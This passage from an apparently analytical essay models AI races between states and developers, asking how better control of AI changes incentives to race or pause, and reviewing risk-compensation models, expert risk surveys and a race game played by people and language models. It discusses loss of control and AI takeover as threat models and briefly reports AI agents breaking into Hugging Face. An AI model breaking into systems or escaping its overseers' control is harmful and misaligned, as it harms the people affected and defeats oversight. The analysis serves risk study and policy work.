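| 99% | 0 | 0.90 | −0.59 | 0.16 | Deadlock |

In a deadlock, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause. With these payoffs, deadlock begins when control rises above about 97%. Neither rival would then accept a pause, even with perfect inspection and enforcement, because each would rather take an even chance of a large win or a bearable defeat.

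A deadlock can't arise in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because a mutual pause there still ends with somebody building superintelligence safely. Each side gives up only the chance to cheat by waiting, so both always have something to gain from an agreement. That pause is closer to the Future of Life Institute's proposal, which would lift its ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, while the pause in the post is closer to a permanent ban. Better control would put more strain on the permanent ban, because states would have to give up a benefit they had come to think they could have safely.

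The worse a defeat would be, the more a state needs to trust its rival before pausing, although the break-even point stays the same. At 85% control, if a defeat is as bad as a win is good, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 63% likely to pause. If a defeat is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 84%. Ash's fear that a rival might secretly finish an obedient AI therefore still matters, as a reason to doubt that the rival will pause. The post quotes a related objection from Aschenbrenner, who expects that any governments alarmed enough to sign a safety treaty would also understand that lasting predominance was at stake, so each would suspect the other of breaking out.

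While control is poor enough, the post is right that verification is the hard part, and that neither side has a reason to cheat once it is sure the other will comply. But an inspection system that took ten years to negotiate under a 15% risk of losing control could come into force after the risk had fallen to 3%, when both governments had a reason to evade it.

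## Why fear of misaligned AI can also drive a race

Doubt about control weakens the incentive to race if both rivals are equally likely to lose control, but governments rarely assume that they are. A government that believes its own engineers are careful and its rival's are reckless may want to finish first because it fears its rival would let a dangerous AI escape.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

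Aschenbrenner made this argument in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the greatest danger to come during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better ones. Developers might then have to stop for six months to find out whether they can trust their systems, or move a large share of their computers from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country two years ahead could stop for that long and still be well in front, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expects it would not stop.

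In Aschenbrenner's plan, an American lead also makes an agreement possible. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepts rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence. He doubts that a treaty could hold before then. The arms reductions of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a treaty stopped both sides short of superintelligence, a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months.

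Rendall and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this would work. The plan depends on China letting itself lose without attacking, and on Washington being able to intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It also depends on the American government using its lead to work on safety. They note that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

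The plan also depends on how the leader gets its lead. Suppose the United States and China would both finish in 2032 at a normal pace. If the United States speeds up, nearly finishes by 2031 and then spends a year on safety, it still finishes in 2032. It has replaced a year of safety work on weaker systems with a year of safety work on a nearly finished one. Advocates of racing think this is an improvement, because researchers learn more from powerful systems and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of the necessary work is political. Better AI doesn't much shorten the time it takes to pass a law or negotiate with a rival.

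### Developers who think they are more careful

A state can also gain a lead without hurrying, by slowing its rival. Anthropic proposes this in *2028* (2026), a paper about competition between the United States and China. It calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. It says these measures might let the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It also wants democracies to adopt AI faster.

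Anthropic gives safety as one of its reasons. It argues that if Chinese developers were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

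These figures are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software is doing what its user wants, and the test doesn't show whether it would resist its developer. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a safety argument for it.

Anthropic began because its founders thought they would be more careful than their employer, OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei explained that he and his colleagues did not believe OpenAI's leadership was taking the risks seriously, so they left to do the work on their own. Whatever its effect on safety, the new company became another competitor to OpenAI.

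Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but their company is caught in a race to be first. This is one account from someone who had just left, but it fits the argument that a company has more reason to hurry when it is more afraid of AI and trusts its competitors less.

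### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

Leaders have not always used their position as Aschenbrenner hopes. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept its promise.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI gave up some commercial advantage when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was open to slowing development, and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Both men spoke after AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Companies may therefore be willing to give up part of a lead after something goes visibly wrong, but this is weak evidence that they would do so before an accident.

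If Anthropic paused development for six months, the United States might still be ahead of China, but OpenAI or Google would probably have overtaken Anthropic. Only the government, or the leading companies acting together, could use the American lead to pause.

Developers must also be able to hold back when tests show danger, or the tests achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. It compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Tests show when the developer has built something more capable than it can handle safely. Competition makes it harder to hold back at that point, so a race undermines much of the research meant to reduce its dangers.

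People also disagree about how long a lead would have to be. One safety researcher, answering Amodei, put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% if Anthropic led by three months, and thought it would be substantially lower if the company had two or three years and used them well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the concrete measures safety advocates want would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in a race it starts with about ten times China's computing power. If so, the United States can take ordinary precautions without first extending its lead. A six-month halt during an intelligence explosion would set it back far more.

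### The value of being first when control is unequal

The formula for equal rivals, cW, can't represent a state that thinks it is more careful. Let c1 be the chance that the state keeps control of its own AI, and c2 the chance that its rival would keep control of the rival's. Finishing first is worth c1 − (1 − c1)C, and finishing second is worth c2(1 − W) − (1 − c2)C. Finishing first is therefore better by

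c1 − c2(1 − W) + (c1 − c2)C.

This follows from the payoffs that Roussel and colleagues use, but the calculation is not theirs, since they give both racing states the same chance of control. The same formula can be written as

c2W + (c1 − c2)(1 + C).

The first part is the ordinary advantage of winning. The second is the benefit of having the safer side build the AI. Whenever the state would keep control and its rival would not, the state gets a safe win, worth 1, instead of a catastrophe, worth −C. These are the results if W is 0.5 and C is 5:

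| Own control (c1) | Rival's control (c2) | Finishing first | Finishing second | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.94 | 0.445 | 0.495 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.40 | −1.15 | 1.55 |
| 80% | 70% | −0.20 | −1.15 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 90% | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

A state that estimates its own control of AI to be 90% reliable and its rival's 70% reliable gains about three times as much by finishing first as it would if both were 99% reliable. Less reliable control can therefore create a stronger incentive to win. Even a small difference between the rivals can be enough. If the rival's control is 70% reliable, the state has a stronger incentive than it would under perfect control once it estimates its own reliability at more than 72.5%. In general, its risk of losing control must be lower than its rival's by a proportion greater than W/(1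 + C), which is one twelfth here. If W and C were both 1, its risk would have to be less than half its rival's.

C cancels out when the rivals are equal, but it matters here. If C rises from 5 to 10, the state with 90% against its rival's 70% sees its gain from finishing first rather than second rise from 1.55 to 2.55. But the value of finishing first falls from 0.40 to −0.10, so the state would no longer build the AI if it were sure that nobody else would. A greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes it more important to beat a careless rival, but makes a state less willing to start building the AI.

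Fear of misaligned AI can lead a state to build an AI even though it would rather nobody built one. Suppose a state thinks it has an 80% chance of controlling the AI it builds, and its rival has a 70% chance. It expects to lose 0.20 even if it finishes first. It should still build if it can finish first and thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to build otherwise. If it thought its rival also had an 80% chance of keeping control, that threshold would be 33%.

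This kind of race should be easier to stop than one between two confident rivals. If each side believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the AI and the other has a 70% chance, an even race is worth −0.375 to each, so both would prefer that nobody built the AI. Each would still gain by breaking an agreement not to build it, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. If both expect 99% control, an even race is worth about 0.69 to each, and neither would want to stop.

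A state that believed it was less careful than its rival would prefer the rival to win, as in the last row, but a government seems very unlikely to say so.

### When both sides think they are the careful one

Roussel and colleagues stress that decisions follow perceptions, so a state acts on how much control it believes it has. Their model assumes that both states know the cost of uncontrolled AI, and they leave cases where the states' beliefs differ to future work.

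Each government is likely to be more confident in its own control of AI than in its rival's. It can question its own engineers and read their safety reports, but it may know about the rival's project only from spies and public boasts. Suppose each side has an 80% chance of keeping control, but believes its own chance is 90% and its rival's is 70%. Each then thinks it gains 1.55 by finishing first instead of second. The true gain is 0.40, and winning is worth −0.20, so two governments that both want to prevent a disaster would be racing hard to build something that neither should build.

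If one state hurries because it thinks its rival is reckless, the rival could also see that haste as confirming its own suspicions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. They argue that the world was not yet in such a race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

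A state could instead try to make its rival more careful. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, helping the rival raise its control from 70% to 90% would cut the state's gain from finishing first from 1.55 to 0.45. Proof that the rival already had 90% control would have the same effect, so published safety tests and visits by inspectors could ease such a race.

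### The least cautious developer decides

Even if most developers judge the danger correctly, the most optimistic one may go ahead. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone.

Suppose that five developers could each build a superintelligence and that the real chance of controlling it is 80%. If C is 5, building is worthwhile only above about 83%, so nobody should build. The developers' estimates are 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The average is right, but the two developers with the highest estimates build anyway. The more developers there are, the more likely that at least one is badly wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries. If each of 72 projects had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at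 least one did would be about 52%. Few of those projects could have built AGI, so the relevant number of projects is much smaller.

The curse also affects developers who judged the danger correctly. Once they know that an overconfident competitor is going ahead, they face the careless rival that Aschenbrenner's argument assumes, which gives them a reason to try to beat it.

The same logic can help if one actor does something useful alone. Rendall and colleagues expect that if a single state solved alignment and shared the solution, others would probably adopt it.

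### Confidence without control

The most dangerous combination is high confidence in control and low real control. The table shows what winning is worth to two equal rivals, using the same values of W and C.

| Control they believe they have | Control they really have | Value of winning, as they see it | Real value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.94 | −0.80 |
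| 70% | 70% | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 70% | 99% | −0.80 | 0.94 |

In the second row, both states race and would reject a pause, although the winner has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the last row, the states make the opposite mistake and may leave a safe and valuable technology unused, but they can correct this later.

Rendall and colleagues worry that if the first AGI seems well aligned, governments, companies and the public will become complacent, just as the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will always work. But an AI that is aligned at first may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

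Governments' confidence that they can control AI could also rise faster than their actual control. Suppose a new method raises the chance of controlling an AI from 70% to 80% but convinces both governments that it is 95%. Before this, neither would have built the AI unless it feared the other would. Afterwards both would build it, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Outsiders may be unable to correct the error. According to Insider.gr, Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, notes that OpenAI calls its latest model safer than earlier ones but that the model may also be less transparent.

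### What experts believe about the risk

Governments might ask experts how likely AI is to remain under human control. In the 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 responses.

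The next survey in the series ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

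*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects much higher figures from several company researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment in 2018, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People who speak out after a colleague's resignation are not a random sample. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that nobody knows how to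 estimate the risk.

Experts also worry about risks other than loss of control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was far lower than extinction, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts ranked competition and the centralisation of power among the five most severe dangers. In a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Most thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society, so better control would do little to reassure them.

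None of these surveys measures c. They cover all future AI, built by anyone at any speed, while a government needs to know the chance that its own project will stay under control. Its estimate may also depend on whom it asks. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. Two governments with different advisers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

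### Whether the concern has reached governments

Roussel and colleagues infer from letters, polls and government action, mostly in 2023 and 2024, that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly. They conclude that a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume, if nothing else changes. Newer evidence supports their first claim. Researchers' median estimate has doubled, and about two-thirds of Americans polled in September 2026 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). That is close to the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos result, but the questions differ too much to show a trend.

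The conclusion about states is weaker. It holds if rivals think they are equally careful, but growing fear also gives a state that distrusts its rival more to gain from finishing first. Official American statements in 2026 show little sign that fear is producing restraint. President Trump said in September that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", and Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that he thinks a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. If he means it, he puts c close to 1, and even an enormous C would hardly affect his decision. His administration has also cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. Still, a president may publicly play down a danger that his officials take seriously.

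The evidence about China is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that statements from Washington and Beijing treat AI as a strategic competition and that Beijing is highly motivated to lead it. Rendall and colleagues see no public Chinese race to superintelligence. Both can be right, since a government can want the best AI industry in the world without trying to build superintelligence. Anthropic also reports growing concern about safety among Chinese researchers and policy experts, though it says Chinese companies' practices have not caught up. But China's apparent restraint could have causes other than concern about safety, such as doubt that superintelligence is possible or a shortage of advanced chips. If chips are the cause, the restraint might end when the shortage does.

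## Whether a stronger race means more danger

Reliable control gives governments a stronger reason to race, but it also makes the winner's AI less likely to escape. Whether the world ends up safer depends partly on what governments would have done without better control methods.

### Two races and a pause

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each of the two equal rivals from the earlier example, who think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. A race with a 15% chance of losing control is worth −0.03 to each, but a race with a 2% chance is worth 0.43, almost as much as the pause.

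However, these rivals can sustain a pause when racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, but not when it carries a 2% risk. If they would have raced anyway, better control cuts the risk from 15% to 2%. If they would have paused, it raises the risk from 0 to 2%. If p is the chance that they would have paused, the overall risk is 2% with better control and (1 − p) × 15% without it, so better control makes a catastrophe more likely only if p is above about 87%. Roussel and colleagues describe present geopolitics as dominated by competition, which suggests that p is much lower.

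A smaller improvement is harder to defend. If new methods cut the risk only to 10% but eliminated any chance of a pause, they would do more harm than good whenever p had been above a third.

The comparison also assumes that only one state builds the AI. If better control led eight states to build their own, each with an independent 2% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 15%. Even 2% is a large risk. If loss of control killed everyone, that would amount to about 160 million expected deaths.

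### A race in which teams choose their own risk

The figures of 15% and 2% treat the risk as fixed, but developers in a race decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) centres its model on that decision.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4 because it takes fewer precautions.

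The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI stays under control. In the example, the winner has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore plays the same role as W, the winner's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

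Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is high, teams differ a lot in capability, so a team can gain little by skimping on safety. When µ is low, a small cut in safety can decide the race.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its safety level alone, for three cases.

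In the no-information case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real state of AI research, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these effects balance when

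s = µ/(en),

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with a µ of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win anyway, so it can afford to be careful, while a weak team gambles. A team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

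again up to a maximum of 1. With two bitter enemies, a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5 and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability. The top team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead, Δ, over the team in second place:

s = Δ/e.

If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. The second team would then have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to overtake. Winning at 0.4 is worth 0.4 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the leader has an 80% chance of winning safely and the second team values that outcome at half its own safe win. It therefore has no reason to try to overtake. A leader with a smaller lead has to take more risk to stay ahead.

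The table gives the overall chance of disaster, worked out from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But when teams have private information and µ is high, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of many. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from about 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

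Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest in their model. The information in the model is about capability, and the teams' safety levels follow from it. The result therefore does not directly count against inspections and published tests that could reassure a government that its rival is careful. But an inspector who visits a laboratory may learn both how careful a rival is and how close behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

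### Cheaper control

Making AI easier to control raises µ in the model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. A new method that halves the speed a team must give up for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling µ. For two bitter enemies, doubling µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to 0% with no information, and from 67% to 42% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk falls as µ rises in all three cases.

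This happens because the teams keep giving up the same amount of speed to be safer, and doing so now produces twice as much safety. They start giving up less speed only when they reach full safety. On this account, better control makes a race safer even though every team is still trying to win.

### When teams spend safety on speed

A driver who gets better brakes may drive faster and so lose some of the added protection, an effect called risk compensation. In an AI race, a team that gets a safer method may do less testing because it thinks it now needs less.

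How much of a safety gain remains depends on the kind of improvement. Armstrong and colleagues consider only changes in µ, but their model can be extended to other cases. The table is for two bitter enemies with no information and a µ of 1.5.

| Improvement | Risk if teams take the same precautions as before | Risk after teams adjust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Precautions cost half as much speed | 25% | 0% |
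| Every AI gets 20 extra percentage points of control, at no cost | 5% | 25% |
| A free method prevents half of all failures | 12.5% | 50% |
| A free method prevents 95% of failures | 1.25% | 5% |

When every AI gets 20 extra points of control, each team cuts its own precautions by 20 points, so the risk stays the same and the AI arrives sooner.

The method that prevents half of all failures doubles the risk. Skipping a precaution gains a team as much speed as before but loses only half as much control, because the method prevents half of the resulting failures. Both teams therefore drop their precautions. With these numbers, a free method makes the race safer only if it prevents more than 75% of failures. The method that prevents 95% reduces the risk, but the risk is still four times as high as it would be if the teams kept their precautions.

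These teams are reckless partly because they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If a disaster were instead three times as bad as a win is good, both teams would take full precautions even without a control method, and the risk would be 0%. The method that prevents half of all failures would change nothing. But the method that prevents 95% would lead both teams to abandon their precautions, and the risk would rise to 5%. A very good method can therefore increase the risk if it leads careful teams to stop taking precautions.

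The results are extreme because the model is simple. Real developers also care about their reputations, their staff and the law. Still, the examples suggest that a safety gain is more likely to survive if it makes careful work easier than if it makes careful work seem unnecessary.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the chance that AGI brings doom rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous. The effect on safety reverses at a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A safety method that needs fewer resources has a similar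 effect to giving firms extra resources, since it leaves them more for both speed and safety, so it might also make AGI either safer or more dangerous.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) on international races for risky technologies, and Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager (2024) examined how uncertainty and information affect the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) count both among the models in which uncertainty, information and competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2024 article to support their claim that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. If that is right, close rivals are probably also the most likely to use a safety gain to go faster.

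### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race by pairing online volunteers and having each play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move of one step forward and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

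The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few units in each round, and earned more for an Unsafe move whatever the other player did. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk.

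*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on language models that played the same game. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
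| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Higher risk reduced Unsafe play among people only a little. They played Unsafe about eight percentage points less often at 60% risk than at 10%, and no less often at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected a difference between 60% and 90%, and added the 10% group after finding none. The three Gemini models played Unsafe steadily less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

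The game's rules may partly explain the human result. If a game lasts nine rounds and one player always plays Safe, the other can win the whole prize by playing Unsafe once. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so a high maximum risk gives players little reason to avoid an occasional Unsafe move.

People responded more to each other than to the risk. A player's odds of playing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in unplanned exploratory analyses and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The models varied more. GPT-5 nano's choices depended mainly on whether it was ahead or behind, while Claude Sonnet 5's depended mainly on what its opponent had just done, as people's did.

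The game also gives a rough measure of risk compensation. A winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about a 34% chance of a setback in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If people in the 10% group had been as careful as those in the 60% group, their chance would have been 5.6%. Their extra risk-taking therefore offset less than one percentage point of a reduction of about 28 points. But the rules capped their risk at 10% however they played, and no one can guarantee a government such a cap.

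Pham and colleagues are cautious about what the models' choices mean. A smaller model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time. Telling models to be risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised their rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own taste for risk, measured before the game, hardly predicted their choices. A government that took strategic advice from a language model might therefore get an answer that depended heavily on how an official worded the question.

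The sums were tiny. A setback cost a player a couple of pounds and hurt nobody else. Loss of control would hurt both sides, so a state would fear a rival's recklessness far more than a player could. Governments also negotiate, spy on each other and take years over decisions, while these players were anonymous and could not talk to each other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often states would take risks, but it shows that people with little to gain may still respond to an unsafe move with one of their own.

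### Harm from an AI that stays under control

Good control doesn't stop a winner from dominating the loser, and it makes deliberate misuse easier.

Let h be the chance that an AI that stays under control leads to some other catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny or an engineered plague. If h is 20% in every case, the total risk is 32% in the race with a 15% chance of losing control, about 22% in the race with a 2% chance, and 20% after a pause that ends with someone building the AI safely. Better control still makes the race safer, but by about 10 percentage points, compared with 13 if h were zero. Most of the risk remains even after the pause.

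Better control can also make the race more dangerous overall. Suppose h is 10% when control is poor, because owners hesitate to use an AI they don't trust, and 25% when control is good. If better control cuts the risk of losing control from 15% to 2%, the total risk still rises from 23.5% to 26.5%. With these numbers, better control increases the total risk if it raises h above about 22%.

The risk of misuse depends on how many people own such an AI as well as on how well it obeys. If a reliable method of control spread to 20 owners, and each had an independent 1% chance of using its AI to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%, which is more than the 15% risk of losing control in the original race. A state that kept the method to itself would avoid this danger, but would be better able to dominate everyone else.

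How much better control helps a small country outside the race depends on how bad it would be to live under the winner. Suppose losing control of the AI is worth −3 to the country. If living under the winner is worth 0, a race with a 15% chance of losing control is worth −0.45 to it and a race with a 2% chance is worth −0.06, so better control clearly helps. If living under the winner is worth −1, the races are worth −1.30 and −1.04. Better control then helps only slightly, and either race is much worse for the country than a world in which nobody builds the AI, which is worth 0. If the two leading states had been holding back only because they feared losing control, a breakthrough in control would then make the country far worse off. The same reasoning may apply to citizens of the winning state if a few people there command the AI.

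A pause offers this country less than it might seem to, because the pause that Roussel and colleagues model still ends with a winner, and the country will have to live under that winner. The country would be better off if the states used the pause to agree on how the winner should treat everyone else.

Sharing the prize would both reduce domination and make the race safer. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", a promise by each developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. They model this promise as a reduction in enmity, because losing matters less when the winner keeps less. In their formula, if the winner gives away half the prize and developers regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. For two teams with public information and a µ of 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 49%.

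Bova and colleagues conclude that developers gain most from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous. But the proposal concerns companies, and they note that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its promise. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have even less to fear from a court. Its rivals would have to decide whether to believe its promise to share before the AI was finished.

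## How rivals may respond before the AI is finished

A state that doubts its rival's promises has to act before the rival's AI is complete, while it can still steal the AI, damage it or bargain over it. If the finished AI obeys its owner and brings a decisive strategic advantage, the loser has no remedy. Katzke and Futerman point out that this follows from the meaning of "decisive", since a winner that the loser could still deter would not have a decisive advantage. An attack meant to prevent such an advantage must therefore happen before the rival gains it.

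### Why a promise may not be enough

In 1995 Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have shared. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

Suppose two equally strong states evenly split an income of 100 a year, so each expects 500 over the next ten years. A war now would cost each side 100 and give the winner the whole 1,000. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 400 from war, and neither wants to fight.

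Then one of the two states comes within a year of finishing an obedient AI, which would let it win a war 95% of the time. If the other state waits and then fights over the remaining 900, it can expect 45, minus the 100 that the war costs. It would do better to give in, and the leader, knowing this, can take everything. Waiting is therefore worth only 50 to the lagging state, its share of this year's income, while attacking now is worth 400. It attacks, and each state can expect 400 instead of 500. The leader could promise to keep splitting the income evenly, but in a year it would have no reason to do so. Even if the leader handed over all of this year's income, the lagging state would get only 100 by waiting.

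Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply the same reasoning to superintelligence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

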